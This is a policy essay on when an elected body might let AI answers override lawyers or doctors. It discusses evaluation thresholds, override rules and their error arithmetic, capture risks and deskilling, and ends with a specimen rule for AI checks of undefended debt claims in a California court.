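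California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows insurers to use AI to review requests for treatment, but only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill.

California's Act can work only if the professional reads the file. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the criticism and said the system did not use AI. A doctor had signed every rejection. The Act requires the reviewer to consider the patient's records and circumstances, which is a better safeguard than a signature, but a regulator would have to inspect files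 or review times to enforce it.

The bills on AI legal advice that state legislatures considered in early 2026 were also restrictive. New York's bill on chatbots posing as licensed professionals covers law as well as medicine. In January, California's Senate passed a bill that would require lawyers to check AI-generated material and bar arbitrators from delegating their decisions to AI. Neither bill bases its restrictions on how often a system is wrong. Under New York's bill, liability for legal advice would be the same for a chatbot that made half as many serious errors as a typical lawyer as for one that made twice as many.

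## What would a democratic override in favour of AI advice require?

An elected body could reasonably let a model's answer override a professional's on a narrow question of fact or settled law, provided independent tests had shown that the model makes fewer serious errors. Greater accuracy would not justify letting the model decide how much risk a client should take, because that decision belongs to the client even when the adviser is a lawyer. The law would also need to protect people who get a wrong answer, and to end the arrangement if the model gets worse.

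### Questions that accuracy can settle

Our tenant's first question is whether her notice has lapsed. A judge will eventually give the right answer, so testers can count how often models and solicitors answer such questions correctly. If models are correct more often, the profession has little claim to final authority over them.

Suppose the notice has not lapsed, and the landlord offers her £2,000 to leave without a fight. Moving would cost her £5,000, and her deposit defence has a 60% chance of success. Accepting would leave her £3,000 worse off, while fighting would cost her £2,000 on average (0.4 × £5,000), ignoring legal costs. A model may estimate the 60% better than her solicitor can, but that does not determine what she should do, because someone who could not afford to lose £5,000 may sensibly choose a certain loss of £3,000.

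In a starker medical example, Pasquale's *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a patient with advanced heart failure who will probably die within three months without open-heart surgery and has a 10% chance of living eleven more months with it. Data cannot show whether that chance is worth the operation to this patient.

Even an accurate adviser can influence such choices. In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) rejects an "accuracy only" view of advice because advisers also decide what to put first and how to frame it. "You will probably win" and "four in ten tenants like you lose their homes" describe the same odds, but the second may persuade more tenants to settle.

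The public should also decide other questions of value, such as how strictly a court should check claims, since stricter checks stop more bad claims but delay more good ones. The bail study by Angelova and colleagues could compare judges with an algorithm only because lawmakers had already settled a similar question. The law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime. If judges had also been free to punish people who refused to admit guilt, nobody could have said whether they or the algorithm decided more accurately.

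Some legal questions look factual but have no single right answer. When competent lawyers regularly disagree about a point, a model that matches the majority is more conventional but not necessarily more correct, so an override should not cover such points. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, similarly expects people to agree more easily on benchmarks for safety than for values such as fairness.

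### What the law would have to contain

Solicitors Journal lists five protections that consumers expect from AI and other unregulated legal services: accuracy, informed consent, human oversight, access to redress and data protection. Much of the existing material on these protections is non-binding guidance. An override would need binding rules, because it would take away a professional's power to stop a mistake.

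The decision has to come from a body with the legal power to make it. In England that means Parliament, or a minister acting under an Act, while in most American states it may mean the state supreme court. Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* points out that rules on who, or what, may deliver legal services already make it harder for courts to buy AI tools. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that a government should need a specific law for each use of AI, or range of uses, rather than treating it like word-processing software, which any department may buy. Otherwise a council could tell its housing advisers to follow a chatbot without a vote.

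The law should also name one narrow task, because a good result on one task is weak evidence about others. The task could be to decide whether a section 21 notice has lapsed. "Give housing advice" would be too broad to test, since it would include the decision about the landlord's offer. A narrow task also helps staff notice when a case falls outside it, for example because the landlord turns out to be a housing association.

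Legislators should set the pass mark before anyone runs the test. If they wait for the results, supporters and opponents can each choose a mark that produces the outcome they want. The mark should be based on serious errors rather than average scores, and the test should compare the model with lawyers working alone and with lawyers using it. The mark should also limit how much worse the model may do for any group of clients. Worledge and colleagues checked their court assistant for such differences by replacing defendants' names with names that Americans associate with different races and genders. Its average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. Laux sees merit in a proposal by the researcher Ben Green that public bodies should have to show by experiment that human oversight works before they rely on it. A government that wants to remove human oversight should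 likewise have to show by experiment that the system works without it.

The evaluator must be independent of the companies that sell the model, the profession that would lose work, and the government that would save money, because all three have a stake in the result. Bogiatzis-Gibbons suggests a supervisory agency whose board members are chosen by the legislature and can lose their posts only for good cause. He takes the idea partly from Sun Yat-sen, the Chinese revolutionary leader, who wanted a separate branch of government to audit and censure officials, as Taiwan's Control Yuan does. Laux warns that auditors who want repeat work may go easy on the companies they audit, and suggests rotating auditors. Because a new auditor takes time to understand a system, he would also set a minimum standard of competence.

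Clients should know that they are getting a model's answer, agree to it, and be able to reach a person. Without a disclosure rule, they may never find out. Route Fifty's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) warned litigants of this in its headline. Consent means little if the alternative is a six-month wait for a solicitor. It cannot work in court, because a party who expected to lose could refuse. Courts should instead tell both sides about the model and let either ask for a judge.

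A client who doubts the answer needs reasons she can check, such as the date the model used and the page it came from. She also needs to be able to appeal to someone who can change the answer and has not relied on the same model. In an eviction case, the appeal has to be decided within days, because winning after the eviction is of little use. Laux suggests that groups make some of these decisions, so that one member's bias or bad motives matter less. He notes that two people are usually too few to improve on each other's judgement, so an appeal panel should have at least three members.

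If the law stops a solicitor from correcting an AI model's answer, it would be unfair to make her pay for the harm that answer causes. The model's provider, or the public body that imposed the model, should compensate the client, who should not have to prove negligence, as under enterprise liability.

The law also needs a stopping rule that automatically suspends the model after too many confirmed serious errors, so that nobody with a stake in the model can delay suspension to wait for more data. The service must keep enough trained staff to take over the same day.

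Finally, an expiry date forces legislators to review the results and vote again. Bad rules can stay in force long after evidence against them emerges, as the 100-to-one ratio for crack cocaine did. Software can make a rule even harder to change. Worledge and colleagues describe this as an open problem for their own assistant, although they designed it so that staff can edit each requirement separately. Some judges in Los Angeles are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, and someone would have to rewrite and retest part of the assistant before it could apply that reading.

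### What may a professional do when she disagrees?

Aircraft makers have faced a similar question. According to Laux, Airbus built flight systems that can overrule the pilot to prevent human error, while Boeing let pilots overrule the system. Lawmakers have at least three options.

| Rule | What the solicitor may do | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Ignore the model's answer without explanation | She replaces sound answers with wrong ones |
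| Follow or give reasons | Reject the answer if she records why | She writes stock reasons, or accepts a wrong answer to avoid the paperwork |
| Binding, subject to appeal | Act on the answer, and ask a panel to change it | A wrong answer stands because nobody appeals |

Suppose a model handles 1,000 files and gets 40 wrong. Under an advisory rule, lawyers override it in 100 files. They correct an error in 25 of them and spoil a sound answer in the other 75, so errors rise from 40 to 90 (40 − 25 + 75). The lawyers correct 62.5% of the model's errors and spoil fewer than 8% of its 960 sound answers. Those same rates would have reduced errors if the model had been less accurate.

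If all errors cost the same, overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are corrections. If the costs differ, let *C* be the average cost of an error that the lawyers correct and *S* the average cost of one they introduce. Overriding then helps if the share of overrides that are corrections is greater than

*S* / (*S* + *C*)

If each error the lawyers correct would have cost the client £5,000 and each error they introduce costs £1,000, clients break even when one override in six is right. The lawyers' 25 corrections would save £125,000 and their 75 mistakes would cost £75,000, so clients as a group would be £50,000 better off, even with more than twice as many errors.

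The advisory rule might also be better than having no model. If the same lawyers would have made 150 errors alone, 90 is a large improvement, though still worse than the model's 40.

If the lawyers must give reasons, and this deters 65 of the 75 mistaken overrides but only five of the 25 good ones, the number of errors falls to 30 (40 − 20 + 10), fewer than the 40 the model makes alone. If the requirement instead deters half of both, the total is 65, fewer than the 90 without the requirement but still more than the model makes alone. The benefit therefore depends on whether writing a reason makes lawyers think harder or just discourages them from overriding. Kentucky's judges had to give reasons for departing from bail recommendations and still went back to their old habits, so somebody has to read the reasons and challenge the poor ones.

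Under a binding rule, the 40 errors stand unless someone appeals. If a panel corrected 15 of them and made three correct answers wrong, 28 errors would remain. But our tenant would not appeal against an answer she had no reason to doubt, so her solicitor should be able to appeal for her.

Research on real overrides does not support one rule for every task. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it, whereas the Los Angeles law students did slightly better than their assistant on most requirements. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the right policy depends on how skilled the decision-makers are. They also cite a medical study in which most departures from the guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, were unjustified. But in another study they cite, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other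 patients did, perhaps because they knew more.

A "follow or give reasons" rule is therefore the sensible starting point. A lawyer who is right to reject the model's answer can act at once, and her written reasons help an evaluator count how many overrides of the model were corrections. Lawmakers should make a model's answers binding on a task only if that count shows that most overrides do harm. An advisory rule needs testing too, since Albright found that recommendations changed bail decisions even though judges could ignore them.

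### Five objections

Pasquale argues that professional judgement cannot be reduced to scores. Doctors must combine facts with values, and nobody can tell in advance which routine appointment will turn into a difficult choice. If a machine handles the routine appointments, no doctor is there to notice when one does. Scores also distort the work they measure. A surgical team judged on 30-day survival can keep a dying patient on a ventilator until day 31. A legal service judged on its error rate might turn away tenants with complicated cases.

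This objection is convincing against an override for psychotherapy or advice on settlements. It is much weaker against a rule about whether a court received some papers by 31 July. Pasquale accepts that software can support professionals, and he wants professionals to help design the measures used to judge them. Lawyers could, for instance, help define a serious error, and the evaluator could then count the errors. The solicitor should still meet the client, because a tenant who asks about a deadline may really be afraid of her landlord. Pasquale's criticism would apply fully to an override that abolished this meeting to save money.

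Lawyers must also be independent of the state, because they often oppose it. If ministers could decide whose legal advice stands, they could approve a model that rarely offered a defence against the government. Judges could not easily correct this, since they might never hear the arguments the model left out. Pasquale connects the pressure to weaken professions with the growth of executive power, and he considers having many separate professions a more democratic way to organise expertise than rule by algorithm.

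A safeguard that fully answers this problem is hard to design, so the override should exclude cases in which the state is the opponent, such as criminal charges, immigration, welfare benefits and council evictions. In private disputes, the override should never stop a lawyer from making an argument in court, though lawmakers could still require her to consider a defence that the model has found and she has missed. The exclusion would leave out many people who badly need help, because their disputes are with the state, but they could still choose to use a model themselves.

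Another objection is that voters and politicians cannot assess the tests. Few would know that a model can meet 94.4% of the criteria yet pass only 20.8% of the assignments, and a campaign could quote whichever figure it preferred. Špecián notes that laypeople struggle to tell which experts are reliable. Public scrutiny doesn't necessarily help either, as Angelova and colleagues found with judges facing re-election.

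Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that citizens can decide which values a system should serve, question experts' claims about its effects and make binding rules without having to choose the accuracy measures. He proposes citizens' assemblies for this, supported by experts from several disciplines so that no single group controls the debate. Špecián suggests that AI advisers could argue against each other before an assembly. Its members could sensibly discuss how many valid claims a court may delay to stop one unlawful judgment, even if none of them could calculate an error rate. Whoever picks the experts would still have a lot of influence. But most voters already rely largely on the profession and its regulators to judge solicitors' competence, which they cannot assess themselves.

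Developers would have the money and the motive to capture the process. They hold the records of how their models behave, employ many of the people who understand those models, and could tune a model to pass a particular test. Something similar has happened with medical treatment guidelines. According to Pasquale, doctors who usually worked for the defence in malpractice cases wrote guidelines that accepted a very wide range of treatment, while those who usually worked for patients wrote strict ones.

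A legislature can make capture harder by rotating the auditors, keeping the test cases secret and charging developers a levy whatever the result. Approving two competing systems would also help, because each company would have a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Leaving the decision to the profession would also risk capture, as when North Carolina's dentists used their licensing board against cheaper competitors. But if a legislature cannot find a competent evaluator without ties to the developers, it should not pass the law.

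Lawyers might also lose the skill they need to check the model. A solicitor who has not worked out a deadline for five years may no longer notice a wrong one, and trainees learn from the routine work that the model would take over. The right to reject an answer would then offer little protection, and legislators would have to renew the law because nobody could do the job without the model. Bogiatzis-Gibbons gives the example of an American state where social workers' loss of skill persisted after the state withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud.

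To prevent this, a service could give lawyers a random 5% of its files to complete before they see the model's answer. For a charity with 20,000 clients a year, that would be 1,000 files. The model could check the lawyers' work before it went out, and a second lawyer could resolve any disagreement, so these clients should not get worse advice. The lawyers would keep up their skills, and the evaluator would have an up-to-date human error rate to compare with the model's. The law should fix the percentage, because a service short of money would be tempted to cut it.

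### A specimen rule for undefended debt claims

Undefended debt claims are a promising place to start, because nobody in court is looking for mistakes on the defendant's behalf. According to California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2014), defendants often do not know whether or how to respond, particularly if they do not realise the original lender sold their debt. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Study of Debt Collection Lawsuits in California Shows Reforms' Impact* (2023) suggests requiring courts to screen every case, whether or not the defendant takes part.

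The rule below is a hypothetical example in which California's legislature wants the Los Angeles court to use an AI system for one check. Its percentages and time limits are invented.

1. When a debt buyer requests a default judgment, an approved AI system must check whether the request exceeds the original claim, and show the passages it compared.
2. If the system reports an excess, the court may not award the higher sum unless a judge or research attorney records why the system is wrong and cites the relevant page.
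3. If the system reports no excess, the court decides the request as it does now. The system may never grant a judgment.
4. The court must send both parties the system's report. Either party may ask a judge to look at the matter afresh, free of charge.
5. Before the court uses the system, an independent evaluator must confirm that it catches at least 90% of excessive requests and wrongly flags no more than 10% of sound ones.
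6. If the system misses an excess, the debt buyer must repay it with interest. The court must pay if the debt buyer cannot.
7. The evaluator must check a random sample every month and suspend the system if it no longer meets either limit.
8. The rule expires after three years unless the legislature renews it.

This is a "follow or give reasons" rule that works in only one direction, since the system can delay a judgment but cannot order anyone to pay. The rule covers only the sum because the results for other checks were weaker. In the study by Worledge and colleagues, students using the assistant missed three of the six real defects over who had owned the debt, and about four in five of their rejections on that ground were wrong. On the date of the last payment, they caught 31 of 32 defects but wrongly rejected about 14% of sound requests. On excessive sums, they caught 17 of 18 defects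 and wrongly rejected about 9% of sound requests, which would just meet both limits. However, the specimen rule would count the assistant's own flags rather than the students' decisions. The study reports the assistant's overall accuracy on this check (93%), but not how many of its mistakes were missed defects and how many were false flags.

If the court received 30,000 such requests a year, a tenth of them excessive, and staff performed like the students, the assistant would help them catch about 2,800 excessive requests instead of 1,800. Staff would also wrongly question about 2,400 sound requests instead of 1,900, although that increase rests on a handful of cases and could be chance. Whether protecting 1,000 more debtors is worth 500 more mistaken queries is a value judgement for the legislature, but it does not seem a hard one, since a debt buyer can answer a query by pointing to the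 right page.

| Requirement | Does the specimen rule meet it? |
|---|---|
| Body with legal power | Probably. The legislature already sets conditions for these judgments, though the courts might resist a rule that bound judges more tightly |
| Narrow task | Yes. It covers one comparison in one kind of case |
| Threshold fixed in advance | No. The limits here were chosen after the results came out, so legislators would have to set their own before a new test |
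| Independent evaluator | Not yet. The team that built the assistant also ran the trial |
| Consent and access to a human | Partly. Both sides can reach a judge, but neither can refuse the check |
| Reasons and appeal | Partly. The system shows its evidence, but a defendant who ignored the claim may ignore the report too |
| Compensation | Partly. Debtors get their money back, but a debt buyer gets nothing for a mistaken delay |
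| Stopping rule | Yes, if the court keeps staff who can do the check unaided |
| Expiry date | Yes |

The biggest gap is in the evidence, because catching 17 of 18 excessive requests is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 73% to nearly 100%. To find 200 excessive requests, an evaluator would have to examine about 2,000 files. In the study, three reviewers spent 14 minutes each on every file, so 2,000 files would take about 1,400 hours. Checking only the sum would take less time, but the evaluator should still use several reviewers, because even on this apparently mechanical question the study's reviewers agreed in only 90% of cases (kappa 0.61).

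Worledge and colleagues suggest that a similar assistant could help with undefended evictions, where staff must compare the rent claimed with leases and payment records. Before extending the rule to those cases, a legislature would need a new test and probably stricter limits, because a tenant could lose her home over a missed error.
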